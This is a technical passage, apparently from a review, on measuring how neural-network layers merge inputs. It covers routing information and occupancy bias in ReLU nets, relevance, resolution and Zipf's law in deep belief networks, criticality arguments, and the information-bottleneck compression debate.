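The information that Π and T together carry about the label Y equals both I(Y;Π) + I(Y;T|Π) and I(Y;T) + I(Y;Π|T). Setting these two sums equal and rearranging proves the formula.

The folding example illustrates each term. Suppose the four inputs are equally likely, and consider two possible labels: whether the input is above 1/2, and whether it is inner (0.3 or 0.7) or outer (0.2 or 0.8). All values are in bits.

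| Label | Layer | Routing | Within-region | Routing loss | I(Y;T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Inner or outer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Inner or outer | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In both cases the fold merges 0.2 with 0.8 and 0.3 with 0.7. This destroys the first label but preserves the second, and only routing loss differs between the two cases. In general, routing loss is positive exactly when inputs from different regions reach the same activations and the mix of labels at those activations differs between the regions.

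### Estimating routing information

Routing information is the only one of these terms that the paper estimates directly. The procedure is to run each of N test inputs through the network, record its accumulated pattern, and count how often each label occurs in each region. The plug-in estimate, so called because it uses observed frequencies in place of the true probabilities, is

Î = Σ (n_yω/N) log₂[n_yω N / (n_y n_ω)]

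Here n_yω is the number of inputs with label y in region ω, and n_y and n_ω are the totals for that label and that region. The estimate does not require choosing a bin width or number of clusters.

The first experiment compared the routing estimate with three established ones on 75 small networks. The datasets were 10,000 artificial points in a plane with seven classes, 569 breast tumour samples, and MNIST images reduced to ten numbers each. Across all 75 networks, the routing estimate correlated strongly with binning (0.91), k-means (0.92) and KSG (0.89), a method that uses distances between neighbouring states. The agreement with binning depended on the settings. In the 15 MNIST networks, with a standard bias correction, the correlation was 0.69 with 8 bins per unit and −0.89 with 30.

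Routing information rose with depth on all three datasets. In the MNIST networks, it rose from about 0.95 bits at the first layer to 2.0 at the third. Only the size of the rise is informative about learning, because dividing regions further can never reduce this estimate.

KSG estimates I(Y;T), so subtracting the routing estimate from it approximates within-region information minus routing loss. In the MNIST networks, the difference was positive at every layer. In the five-layer networks trained on the artificial points, it became negative by the last layer, which suggests that routing loss had come to exceed within-region information. This evidence of harmful folding is indirect because KSG estimates also contain errors. For example, KSG gave values at or near zero for the five tumour networks with many identical states, although four of those networks classified more than 96% of the test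 samples correctly.

### When almost every region holds one sample

If every test input is alone in its region, the region identifies the input and therefore its label. The estimate then equals the entropy of the labels, whatever the network has learned. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* uses two measures to detect this problem. Occupancy is the number of regions that contain test inputs divided by the number of test inputs, which equals 1 minus He and colleagues' redundancy ratio. The singleton fraction is the share of those regions that contain only one test input.

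These numbers can differ considerably. One group of networks trained on the artificial points averaged 822 regions for 2,000 inputs, an occupancy of 0.41. Of these regions, 54% held a single input, but only 22% of the inputs were alone in their region. For the tumour data, networks with three layers of 25 units had an occupancy of 0.90 and a singleton fraction of 0.93, so their estimates are uninformative.

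The second experiment trained 140 networks on MNIST images reduced to between 2 and 20 numbers. Occupancy at the third and last hidden layer rose quickly with width:

| Units per layer | 2 numbers per image | 10 numbers | 20 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 25 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Repeating the training does not reveal the bias. The spread between repeated runs was 0.15 bits at occupancies below 0.05 and 0.03 bits above 0.3, so the estimate varied least where its bias was largest. Four standard bias corrections did not help either. At occupancies above 0.3, one subtracted 3.7 bits on average and produced negative information, which is impossible. Above 0.9, the other three left the estimate within 0.07 bits of its ceiling.

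Moderate occupancy does not guarantee a meaningful result. In the paper's control experiment, networks were trained on the artificial points with randomly shuffled labels. Those with three layers of 25 units had an occupancy of only 0.25 and classified just 16% of test points correctly, yet their estimated information about the true labels was 2.43 bits, compared with 2.54 bits after normal training and a maximum of 2.64. Each class lay in its own part of the plane, so any sufficiently fine division of the plane would have given information about the true labels.

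### Grouping regions with similar linear maps

This crowding also occurs outside image data. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) found 7,423 regions for about 7,900 training samples of credit data, and 98% of the regions contained only one label. It proposed merging small regions, and regions with similar linear maps, to simplify the network.

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* uses a similar idea to improve its estimate. It groups two regions if the same units are on at the current layer and their matrices A and A′ satisfy

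‖A − A′‖ / [½(‖A‖ + ‖A′‖)] ≤ ε

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The left side ranges from 0 to 2, and the useful tolerances ε were about 0.2 to 0.5. Grouping only removes distinctions, so it cannot increase the information.

Grouping works only if the network has many regions with nearly the same map. For images reduced to ten or more numbers, with ε = 0.5, grouping brought the estimate 0.27–0.43 bits below its ceiling in networks with 15 units per layer. The reduction was at most 0.07 bits with 25 units and practically zero with 50. Grouping also failed to remove the false signal from shuffled labels in the wide networks, where 2.33 bits remained at ε = 0.3.

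Changing the tolerance from ε = 0.3 to ε = 0.5 also changed the estimate by up to 0.30 bits. As with any distance rule, region A can match B and B can match C without A matching C, so the groups depend on the order in which the procedure visits the regions. At ε = 0.3, the order changed the estimate by at most 0.15 bits.

Two inputs can merge even when their regions have very different maps. In the folding example, 0.2 and 0.8 have identical activations at layer 2, but the active unit computes 2x for 0.2 and 2 − 2x for 0.8. The slopes are 2 and −2, so the distance between the maps is 2, the largest possible value, and no tolerance below 2 would group them. Two regions with the same map can also hold inputs with quite different activations.

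### Which definition suits which question

| Question | Suitable definition |
|---|---|
| Must all later layers treat these inputs identically? | Exact equality of everything passed forward |
| How does a network with binary units group its inputs? | Binary hidden units |
| Do these inputs switch on the same units at this layer? | Single-layer activation pattern, or thresholded activations if the units are not ReLU |
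| Does the network apply the same linear map to these inputs? | Accumulated pattern, which is sufficient but not necessary |
| How much information remains at a stated precision? | Bins, with their width reported |
| Could noise of a stated size make these two inputs indistinguishable? | Distance within the noise level |
| Do similar inputs form groups? | Clusters, with the method and settings reported |
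| Has folding destroyed information about the label? | Activations and accumulated patterns together |

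## Counting merged inputs layer by layer

Song and colleagues measured merging by reducing each layer to a list of group sizes. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Pass M inputs through the network.
2. At each hidden layer, replace every unit's value with 0 or 1. The resulting string of digits is the input's state at that layer.
3. Count the inputs in each state. A state s holds kₛ inputs.
4. Count the states of each size. There are mₖ states that hold exactly k inputs.
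5. Use these counts to calculate two entropies, the resolution H[s] and the relevance H[k].

Resolution is the average number of bits needed to record an input's state. Relevance is the entropy of the group sizes:

H[k] = −Σ (k·mₖ/M) log₂(k·mₖ/M)

The sum runs over all group sizes that occur. Groups of size k together hold k·mₖ inputs, so k·mₖ/M is the probability that a randomly chosen input is in a group of size k. Marsili and Roudi trace the formula to linguistics, where Balasubrahmanyan and Naranan called it the "degenerate entropy". It is not directly connected to the relevant quantities of the renormalisation group.

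The two entropies are closely related. The logarithm in the formula splits into log₂(k/M) + log₂ mₖ, and averaging −log₂(k/M) over all inputs gives the resolution. Therefore

H[k] = H[s] − ⟨log₂ mₖ⟩

where the angle brackets mean an average over inputs. The subtracted term is the uncertainty about an input's state that remains once its group size is known. Relevance can never exceed resolution, and the two are equal when no two groups have the same size.

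Song and colleagues write the relation differently, as H[k] = log M − ⟨S⟩, and describe S as the logarithm of the number of states of a given size, log mₖ. With that S, the formula is wrong unless every input has its own state. It is correct if S is instead the logarithm of the number of inputs in those states, log(k·mₖ), because the formula is then the definition of relevance rearranged. *On sampling and modeling complex systems* (2013) uses log(k·mₖ) for the same entropy.

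### Eight inputs through four layers

The next table follows eight inputs that gradually merge into one group. All entropies are in bits.

| Layer | Group sizes | Resolution H[s] | ⟨log₂ mₖ⟩ | Relevance H[k] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 2.16 | 0.59 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 4, 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At layer 2, three inputs are in a group of three, two are in a group of two, and three are alone. The probabilities of the three sizes are 3/8, 2/8 and 3/8, which gives a relevance of 1.56 bits. Only size 1 occurs more than once, so ⟨log₂ mₖ⟩ is 3/8 × log₂ 3 = 0.59. Subtracting this from the resolution of 2.16 bits also gives 1.56, allowing for rounding. The other formula gives the same answer, 3 − 1.44 = 1.56, if S counts inputs. If S counted states, it would give 3 − 0.59 = 2.41, which is impossible because it exceeds the resolution.

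Layer 2 has the highest relevance possible for a grouping of eight inputs. Four different group sizes would need at least 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 inputs, and the most even split of eight inputs among three sizes is 3, 3 and 2.

Layer 3 shows that a grouping can be good even when its relevance is low. If the inputs were four cats and four dogs, the layer could separate them perfectly and still have a relevance of zero. Moving one input to the other group would introduce a mistake, but it would also change the group sizes to 5 and 3 and raise the relevance to 0.95 bits.

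The same problem affects large datasets with few groups. Ten groups of exactly 6,000 digits each have a resolution of 3.32 bits and a relevance of zero. If the ten sizes all differ slightly, the relevance is also about 3.32 bits. *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports a hidden-layer entropy of 3.319 bits for an MNIST classifier, very close to log₂ 10. Ten roughly equal groups would give that resolution, but it barely constrains the relevance. Relevance is more informative when there are many small groups and their sizes often coincide.

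### Why group sizes might carry information

Marsili and Roudi argue that, without other knowledge of the states, we can distinguish them only by their frequencies. Two states that each hold seven inputs, for example, are then indistinguishable. On this view, ⟨log₂ mₖ⟩ is noise, and relevance is an upper limit on what we can learn from the sample about the process that generated the data.

In *Maximal Relevance and Optimal Learning Machines*, Duranthon, Marsili and Xie (2019) derive a lower limit on the information that a network's state carries about the features of the data. They assume that states representing the same features have the same probability. A state's probability is then a function of its features, so by the data-processing inequality the state must carry at least as much information about the features as about its own probability. This lower limit equals the entropy of −log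 p(s), where p(s) is the probability that the network assigns to state s. They call this entropy relevance, and add that the true amount of information may be much higher.

A network, however, can use more than the counts. If one state holds 40 fours and another holds 40 sevens, the next layer receives a different string of digits for each state and can treat them differently. Relevance does not measure this difference. Marsili and Roudi acknowledge that other knowledge about the states, such as the distances between them, can add information.

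Evidence from ordinary clustering is mixed. Marsili and Roudi compared ten clustering methods on the daily returns of 4,000 stocks. When there were many small clusters, the sum H[s] + H[k] best predicted which method came closest to a reference classification. But a broader study they cite, by Sikdar and colleagues, compared methods at the correct number of clusters and found that resolution alone was the best predictor.

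### Why maximal relevance gives a power law

Song and colleagues conjectured that a good layer has the highest relevance possible at its resolution. This predicts a particular distribution of group sizes.

Let pₖ = k·mₖ/M be the fraction of inputs in groups of size k. The task is to maximise H[k] while fixing the resolution at some value R and keeping the fractions summing to 1. The standard method is to add each constraint with a multiplier, here β and λ:

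F = H[k] + β(H[s] − R) + λ(Σ pₖ − 1)

In natural logarithms, H[k] = −Σ pₖ log pₖ and H[s] = −Σ pₖ log(k/M). Setting the derivative of F with respect to pₖ to zero gives

−log pₖ − 1 − β log(k/M) + λ = 0

so pₖ is proportional to k^(−β). Dividing by k gives the number of groups:

mₖ ∝ k^(−β−1)

This is a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The derivation treats mₖ as continuous, although counts are whole numbers. According to Marsili and Roudi, a later calculation that allowed for random sampling gave the same law.

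The multiplier β is also the rate at which relevance rises as resolution falls among groupings with maximal relevance. Reducing resolution by a small amount, such as 0.1 bits, raises relevance by 0.2 bits if β = 2 but by only 0.05 bits if β = 0.5. The sum H[s] + H[k] therefore peaks at β = 1, where the loss in resolution equals the gain in relevance.

At β = 1, mₖ is proportional to 1/k². The number of groups with at least k inputs is then proportional to 1/k, so the size of the r-th largest group is proportional to 1/r. This is Zipf's law, which George Zipf made famous through his work on word frequencies. Inputs are spread evenly over the logarithm of group size, so groups of 10 to 20 hold about as many inputs in total as groups of 100 to 200. As β increases, small groups hold a larger share of the inputs.

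The reason for weighting resolution and relevance equally is less clear. An input's state determines its group size, so H[s] already includes H[k], and the sum H[s] + H[k] counts relevance twice. Duranthon and colleagues justify the equal weights with a change of variable. Let f = k/M be a state's frequency and E = −log f its code length. Changing the variable from f to E adds the average of −log f, which is the resolution, to the entropy. The sum therefore estimates the entropy of E at the precision the sample allows. It is largest when group sizes are spread as widely as possible on a logarithmic scale. This explains what the sum measures, but doesn't prove that a layer with a high sum is a good one.

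### The experiment on handwritten digits

Song and colleagues tested these ideas on the deep belief network described earlier, whose ten hidden layers had 500, 250, 120, 60, 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 units. They trained each layer for 200 passes and averaged the results of twelve runs.

Resolution fell at every layer. Relevance increased up to layer 8 and then fell. It was close to the theoretical maximum up to layer 6. The group sizes followed a power law at every layer, with β decreasing from shallow to deep layers.

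The network's narrowing explains only part of the merging. Sixteen binary units have 65,536 possible states, enough for every image to have its own. Layers 1 to 7 all had at least 20 units, so their width didn't force any images to merge. Layer 8 had 15 units and only 32,768 possible states, which made some merging unavoidable.

The main prediction was that the layer with β = 1 would be best at generating new digits. To test a layer, Song and colleagues started from 60,000 random states and passed values back and forth 10,000 times between that layer and the one before it. They then passed the results down to the visible units to produce images. A separate classifier with an error rate of 1.6% labelled the images. The score was 1/D, where

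D = Σ P(label) log[P(label)/Q(label)]

P is the share of each digit in the training data, and Q is its share in the generated images. D is zero if the shares match exactly.

Layer 6 had the best score, the largest H[s] + H[k], and a β of about 1. Images from layer 2 were varied but included some odd-looking digits, while those from layer 10 were stereotyped. The best layer came before relevance peaked at layer 8, as the theory predicts. Once β drops below 1, relevance can keep rising, but by less than resolution falls.

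The score measures only the balance between digits. A network that produced the same ten perfect images over and over, one for each digit, would have D = 0 and an infinite score. The result therefore supports a link between β and balanced output, but not the broader claim that layer 6 reproduces the variety of the training data.

Song and colleagues also measured a classification error, the share of images whose label differs from the most common label in their state. The error was low at layer 6 and high in the deepest layers. In shallow layers it is low almost automatically, because an image alone in its state always has that state's most common label.

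The best layer also had β close to 1 in other narrowing networks and in a network trained on images of lowercase letters. Shallow networks and deep networks that did not narrow generated digits poorly. Group sizes in these networks, and in networks trained to have sparse connections or sparse activity, still followed approximate power laws, but with lower relevance. A power law alone therefore does not show that a network generates well.

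### Untrained networks, shuffled pixels and k-means

Three comparisons test whether the results reflect learning, the structure of the data or the counting method.

| Grouping | Resolution | Relevance and group sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | Spread evenly from high to low across the layers | Relevance near the maximum up to layer 6; power laws at every layer |
| Untrained network | Mostly near the top or bottom of the range | High relevance and power laws at the few layers in between |
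| Network trained on shuffled pixels | Mostly near the top or bottom of the range | Relevance far below the maximum at layers in between |
| k-means clusters of the images | Set by the chosen number of clusters | Lower relevance than the trained network; no power law |

The untrained network had the same layer widths but random weights, and its groups mixed different digits. But its few layers with intermediate resolution still had both high relevance and power laws, so finding these two properties in a layer does not show that it has learned anything.

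Shuffling the pixels within each image destroys shapes but keeps the amount of light and dark. A network trained on the shuffled images did not develop the even spread of resolutions, so the spread depends on structure in the data as well as on the training method and layer widths.

Song and colleagues found that the k-means clusters had lower relevance and showed no power law, and concluded that the power law comes from the network and not from the data. This evidence is limited because k-means is only one way of grouping images and tends to avoid very uneven clusters. Another clustering method might produce a power law from the same pixels.

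### Classifiers with thresholded activations

Song and colleagues also looked for power laws in two kinds of network trained to classify digits. The first was a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a fully connected network, here with one hidden layer of either sigmoid or ReLU units. The second was a convolutional network (CNN), which applies the same small filters across an image. It had two convolution layers, each followed by max pooling, and then one fully connected hidden layer.

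After thresholding, the group sizes in the fully connected hidden layer followed power laws in all three cases. Layers with β below 1 had substantial classification error, again measured against the most common label in each state.

These tests varied the width of one hidden layer and did not follow the images through successive layers. They show that power laws also occur in thresholded classifiers, but not that classifiers merge images gradually with depth. Two images with the same binary state could still get different answers, because the output layer receives the full activations.

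### Why layers might have to be near a critical point

The experiment does not explain why training leads to power laws. Xie and Marsili (2021), in *A random energy approach to deep learning*, looked for an explanation in the random energy model, which physicists developed to study disordered materials. Each state s has an energy equal to −log p(s) plus a constant, so common states have low energy. The model replaces the actual energies with independent random numbers whose spread is Δ.

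When Δ is small, the probability is shared among a number of states that grows exponentially with the number of units, n. When Δ is large, a handful of states have nearly all of it. The change happens at a critical point:

Δ* = γ(n log 2)^(1 − 1/γ)

Here γ describes the shape of the energy distribution. Below Δ* and for γ above 1, the entropy of the states in a large layer is approximately

H[s] = [1 − (Δ/Δ*)^(γ/(γ−1))] n log 2

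Xie and Marsili retrained the same ten-layer network on MNIST and on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. For each layer, they found the Δ at which the model's entropy matched the layer's measured resolution. Δ was close to Δ* in these trained networks, but often far from it in untrained networks and networks trained on shuffled images.

This test doesn't work for wide layers. With 60,000 images, resolution cannot exceed log 60,000, or 11.0 in natural units, while n log 2 is 346.6 for a layer of 500 units. If every image has its own state and γ = 2, the formula gives Δ/Δ* = 0.98 for that layer, whatever the network has learned. For 25 units, it gives 0.60. Xie and Marsili note that layers with about 100 units or more look critical even before training. The estimate also uses only the layer's width and resolution, so it is not independent evidence about how the energies are distributed.

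Their second argument concerns how information passes between layers. For a given image, the most likely state of a layer is the one that maximises the sum of two terms:

- log p(s), which depends on how common the state is overall
- a term for how well the state fits the image, given the layers below.

Every image gets the same state if the first term dominates, while nearly every image gets its own if the second does. Both extremes occur in untrained networks.

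Xie and Marsili treat the second term as random, with spread Θ. For each state s, the network uses the best match among the very many states of the layer below. Statistics of extreme values then lead to a simple result:

q(s) ∝ p(s)^b, with b = Θ*/Θ

Here q(s) is the share of images that reach state s, p(s) is the probability with which the network generates from it, and Θ* is the critical spread. The paper uses β for both the exponent b and the exponent of the group sizes, but these are different quantities. The two distributions match only if b = 1, which requires Θ = Θ*. If b is below 1, p is more concentrated than q, so the network generates mainly the most common patterns. If b is above 1, p is flatter than q, and the network generates too many unusual patterns. Xie and Marsili connect the first case with the stereotyped digits from deep layers and the second with the noisy digits from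 shallow layers.

The argument explains why a well-trained network might be near a critical point, but it relies on the assumption that energies are independent, and training creates dependencies between them. Xie and Marsili accept that the assumption is "questionable if taken too seriously", and expect the results to depend mainly on how many states have each energy. Their conclusion resembles Schoenholz and colleagues' finding that signals travel deepest at the boundary between order and chaos, but that finding was for networks with random weights.

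Xie and Marsili also found that a common test for criticality can give the wrong answer. The test introduces an artificial temperature and locates the value at which the energies vary most. In a restricted Boltzmann machine with 22 hidden units, the variation should have peaked at an inverse temperature of 1, which corresponds to the trained network, but it peaked at about 2.23. The entropy of the energies did peak near 1.

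### Power laws without fine-tuning

Physicists have long debated whether Zipf's law shows that a system is near a critical point. Mora and Bialek (2010) argue in *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* that Zipf's law is, "in a certain precise sense, a signature of criticality". Under Zipf's law, the logarithm of the number of states rises linearly with energy, with a slope of 1. In the usual thermodynamic formula, a straight line corresponds to infinite specific heat, which is a mark of a critical point.

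Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta (2013) derived the same law another way in *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning*. Suppose N binary units don't interact but all respond to one hidden variable, which changes between observations. About e^(N·h(x)) states have a fraction x of the units on, where h(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x). If the hidden variable varies widely, every fraction x is reasonably common, so each state with that fraction has a probability of about e^(−N·h(x)). The number of states with a given probability is therefore inversely proportional to that probability, which is Zipf's law.

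Zipf's law can arise without tuning any parameter to a special value. In calculations with 100 units, the law held when the standard deviation of the hidden variable was between 1 and 100, but failed at 0.1. Schwab and colleagues also simulated 200 units that responded to the hidden variable in different ways. They plotted log probability against log rank and measured a slope of −1.012, where Zipf's law predicts −1. Adding random interactions between the units changed the slope only to −1.011.

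The units in a neural network's layer also all respond to the same image, so properties such as the digit or the thickness of the pen stroke could be the hidden variable. The shuffled images partly test this, because their overall brightness still varies. With these images, the intermediate layers were far below maximal relevance, so variation in brightness alone doesn't seem to be enough, though real digits vary in many other ways.

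Schwab and colleagues suggest changing how much a suspected hidden variable varies and checking whether the power law changes too. For a network, this could mean comparing the full set of digits with a subset that has nearly the same stroke thickness. Song and colleagues did not include such a test, though they acknowledge that power laws can arise in much more general settings than critical phenomena. The hidden-variable mechanism does not fully explain their result, because it predicts β = 1 and they found that β changed steadily with depth.

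Ngampruetikorn, Nemenman and Schwab (2023), in *Extrinsic vs Intrinsic Criticality in Systems with Many Components*, bring the two explanations together, calling criticality intrinsic if it comes from finely tuned interactions and extrinsic if it comes from an outside variable. Both make the mutual information between two halves of a system grow with the number of units N, as ½ log₂ N for one outside variable and as ¼ log₂ N for a model magnet at its critical temperature. Away from that temperature, the magnet's mutual information stops growing. They found that Zipf's law is a robust result of extrinsic criticality but can be hard to observe in systems that really are at a critical point. Whether a layer follows Zipf's law is therefore weak evidence about whether it is finely tuned.

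High relevance doesn't require a critical point either. Duranthon and colleagues calculated the relevance of model magnets with n spins. In the simplest magnet, it grew as ½ log n, or ¾ log n at the critical point. With a different arrangement of positive and negative couplings, it reached about 1.57 log n. They conclude that being at a critical point helps if the model has one, but a model can learn well without one.

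### When most states hold one input

Relevance depends heavily on the number of inputs. If no two inputs share a state, resolution is log₂ M and relevance is zero, as in the first row of the eight-input table. The shallow layers of the MNIST network are close to this case. Their low relevance might mean that they do not group digits, or that 60,000 images are too few to reveal groups among the 2⁵⁰⁰ possible states of 500 units.

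Random grouping, however, produces relevance where there is no structure. Suppose 60,000 inputs each land in one of 60,000 equally likely states. Some states will hold one input, some two or three, and some none. The relevance of this grouping is about 1.9 bits and its resolution about 15.0 bits, out of a possible 15.9. A relevance of 1.9 bits at that resolution is therefore not evidence that a layer has found patterns. Randomly assigning the inputs to states at a similar resolution is an easy control to add.

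Estimates of β are also unreliable in the shallowest and deepest layers. In shallow layers, nearly all groups are very small, so a power law can be fitted only over a short range of sizes. The deepest layers have few groups, at most 32 in a layer with 5 units. Marsili and Roudi compared the exponents that Song and colleagues measured with those predicted from the slope of relevance against resolution. The two agreed well near β = 1, but the predictions were too high for shallow layers and too low for deep ones. *Cognitive Limits Shape Language Statistics* (2025) describes a related problem in calculations on word frequencies, where there are too few distinct elements to represent the distribution accurately when the exponent corresponding to β is below 1.

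A measurement should include the number of inputs M, the fraction of inputs that share their state with no other input, and the range of sizes used to fit β. Repeating the measurement on random halves of the data shows whether the results depend on sample size. Resolution should be compared with its two upper limits, which are log₂ M bits for the sample and n bits for a layer of n binary units.

### Later replications

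The pattern in resolution also appeared in the networks that Xie and Marsili retrained. After 64 passes through the data, the trained layers were spread evenly across the range of resolution for images of both digits and clothing, while untrained layers and layers trained on shuffled images were mostly near the extremes.

Duranthon and colleagues tested relevance in restricted Boltzmann machines with 15 to 70 hidden units, using 60,000 MNIST images reduced to 144 pixels each. During training, each machine quickly approached the highest H[s] + H[k] possible at its resolution. This extends the finding about relevance to networks of different widths, but not the finding about depth, since each machine had only one hidden layer. In machines with at most 24 hidden units, they could calculate the energy of every state, and the energies spread out as training progressed.

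They also compared small models with five hidden units on votes by the nine US Supreme Court justices in 895 cases and on patches of 3 × 3 pixels from MNIST. The models with the highest relevance fitted both datasets best over a wide range of resolutions. A machine whose units all follow normal distributions was an exception to the general link between learning and relevance, because training adjusts its means and correlations but leaves its relevance unchanged.

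In *Plasticity across neural hierarchies in artificial neural network*, Caputo (2023) trained the 500-to-5 network on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a set of handwritten letters, and examined how the units in a layer depend on one another instead of repeating the relevance measurements. A model with interactions only between pairs of units described shallow layers well, but deep layers also had interactions among larger sets of units. Because sampling was again a problem in wide layers, Caputo estimated the strength of these interactions there from ten randomly chosen units at a time and averaged over 20 choices. The deep layers also came closer to a theoretical distribution called the Hierarchical Feature Model, a result that Caputo and Marsili (2024) developed further in *Statistical Signatures of Abstraction in Deep Neural Networks*.

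Marsili co-wrote or supervised all of these follow-up studies, so they are not independent replications. But Marsili and Roudi cite a different group, Rule and colleagues, who also found power laws in the hidden states of trained restricted Boltzmann machines.

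## Measuring merging in real-valued networks, and its link to generalisation

Counting group sizes works only if inputs can share exactly the same state. For networks with real-valued activations, researchers have mostly tracked I(X;T), the mutual information between the input X and a layer's state T. Much of this work comes from a dispute about whether training reduces I(X;T) and whether that reduction explains generalisation, a network's ability to handle inputs it was not trained on.

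### The information-bottleneck claim

The information bottleneck is a principle for choosing a summary T of an input X. A good summary keeps information about the label Y and discards the rest, so one minimises I(X;T) minus a constant times I(T;Y).

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that ordinary training does this without being set up to. They trained small networks of tanh units, with layers narrowing from 12 units to 2, to give a yes-or-no answer for each of the 4,096 possible 12-bit strings. To estimate the information, they divided each unit's range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and treated activations in the same bin as equal. They repeated the training from 50 random starting points.

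During the first few hundred epochs, or passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the next thousands of epochs, they lost information about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this loss of information "compression" and believed it was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting". Overfitting means fitting the training data at the expense of accuracy on new data.

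Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each change to the weights from a small random batch of examples. After about 350 epochs, the variation in these changes between batches was larger than their average. They argued that the weights then drift randomly, within the limits set by the training error, and that this erases details of the input.

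Compression did not always help, even in their own experiments. In networks trained on only 5% of the inputs, it also removed information about the label. In *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Shwartz-Ziv (2021) still maintained the two-phase account and reported that compression also contributed to generalisation in theoretical ensembles of infinitely wide networks.

Compression in this sense happens at one layer during training, whereas merging happens between layers of one network. The two are connected because a layer's I(X;T) falls only if its states become less useful for telling inputs apart.

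### Why the exact information does not fall

In a deterministic tanh network with continuous inputs, the exact value of I(X;T) is infinite, so it cannot show compression. For example, if a unit outputs tanh(x), each further digit of the output determines more digits of x, without limit. In the formula I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X), the term H(T|X) is minus infinity because the input fixes the output exactly.

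With a finite set of inputs, the mutual information I(X;T) is finite but constant. Functions such as tanh and the sigmoid are strictly monotone, meaning that a larger input always gives a larger output. Networks with such functions keep all inputs distinct for almost every choice of weights, so I(X;T) equals H(X) before, during and after training. In this experiment, H(X) is log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits. ReLU is not strictly monotone, so ReLU layers can merge inputs.

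The published curves measured the information in the binned activations, which is why they could fall. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld and colleagues recalculated the curves with narrower bins and found that they approached a flat line at 12 bits. Binning also forces some inputs to share a label in the narrowest layer, where two units with 30 bins each allow only 900 labels for the 4,096 inputs.

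### Changing the activation function and the bins

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the compression in tanh networks in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, updated from a 2018 conference paper). They then replaced tanh with ReLU and used 100 bins between the smallest and largest activations seen during training. The measured information rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, using an estimator without bins.

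Saxe and colleagues traced the difference to saturation. Weights usually grow during training, which pushes tanh outputs towards −1 and 1, so many inputs fall into the outermost bins. A single tanh unit with very large weights uses only two bins and carries about 1 bit. A ReLU unit is flat only on its negative side, and its positive outputs spread out as the weights grow.

Changing only the bins also removed the compression in most layers of the tanh network. Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly over each unit's weighted sum instead of its output, which makes them much narrower for outputs near −1 and 1. With bins as fine as the computer's number format, the information in most layers stayed at 12 bits.

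Their results also contradict the proposed cause, randomness in the training steps. Tanh networks compressed just as much when trained with batch gradient descent, which has no such randomness because every step uses the whole training set. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) likewise attributes the tanh result to randomness introduced by the measurement.

The measured information need not predict generalisation, because rescaling the weights can change it without changing the network's outputs. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. Dividing w₁ by 10 and multiplying w₂ by 10 leaves every output unchanged, so both networks generalise identically. If the input has a standard normal distribution and we measure the middle value with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the information is ½ log₂(1 + w₁²/0.1²). This is 3.33 bits for w₁ = 1 and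 0.5 bits for w₁ = 0.1.

### Adding noise and counting clusters

Goldfeld and colleagues made the limited precision part of the network itself. Their method has four steps:

1. Add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the output of every hidden unit, during both training and testing. Layer l then computes T_l = f_l(T_{l−1}) + noise.
2. Run all the inputs through the network and record the values of f_l, before the layer adds its own noise. Centre a normal distribution of width σ on each recorded point. The entropy of this mixture estimates h(T), the total spread of the layer's states.
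3. Run one input x many times, with fresh noise in the earlier layers, and calculate the entropy in the same way. This estimates h(T|X = x), the spread that noise alone causes.
4. Average the result of step 3 over the inputs and subtract it from h(T) to get I(X;T).

Two states are easy to tell apart if the distance between them is many times σ, and practically indistinguishable if it is a small fraction of σ. The result is therefore roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that can still be told apart under the noise. For example, 3 bits correspond to about eight clusters of equal size.

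This measures near-merging at a stated precision. Later layers also receive the noise, so the data-processing inequality holds, which it need not do for bins used only in the analysis. Small amounts of noise hardly change the network's performance. An image network made about 50 errors on the MNIST validation images without noise, 51 with σ = 0.1, 86 with σ = 0.2 and about 2,200 with σ = 0.5.

### One neuron and four inputs

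Goldfeld and colleagues illustrated the method with a single unit that outputs tanh(wx + b) plus noise with σ = 0.01. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class, and 3 belongs to the other. Training set the bias b to about −2.3w, which places the steep part of the tanh curve between the inputs 1 and 3.

The table gives the distances between neighbouring outputs as w grows, with b set to −2.3w and four equally likely inputs. The last two columns compare the information that remains after noise is added with the entropy of the noise-free outputs sorted into 30 equal bins.

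| Weight w | Distance, −3 to −1 | Distance, −1 to 1 | Distance, 1 to 3 | Information with noise | Entropy with bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.189 | 0.199 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.061 | 0.357 | 0.908 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.136 | 1.466 | 1.51 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.000004 | 0.011 | 1.874 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 4 | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00006 | 1.993 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

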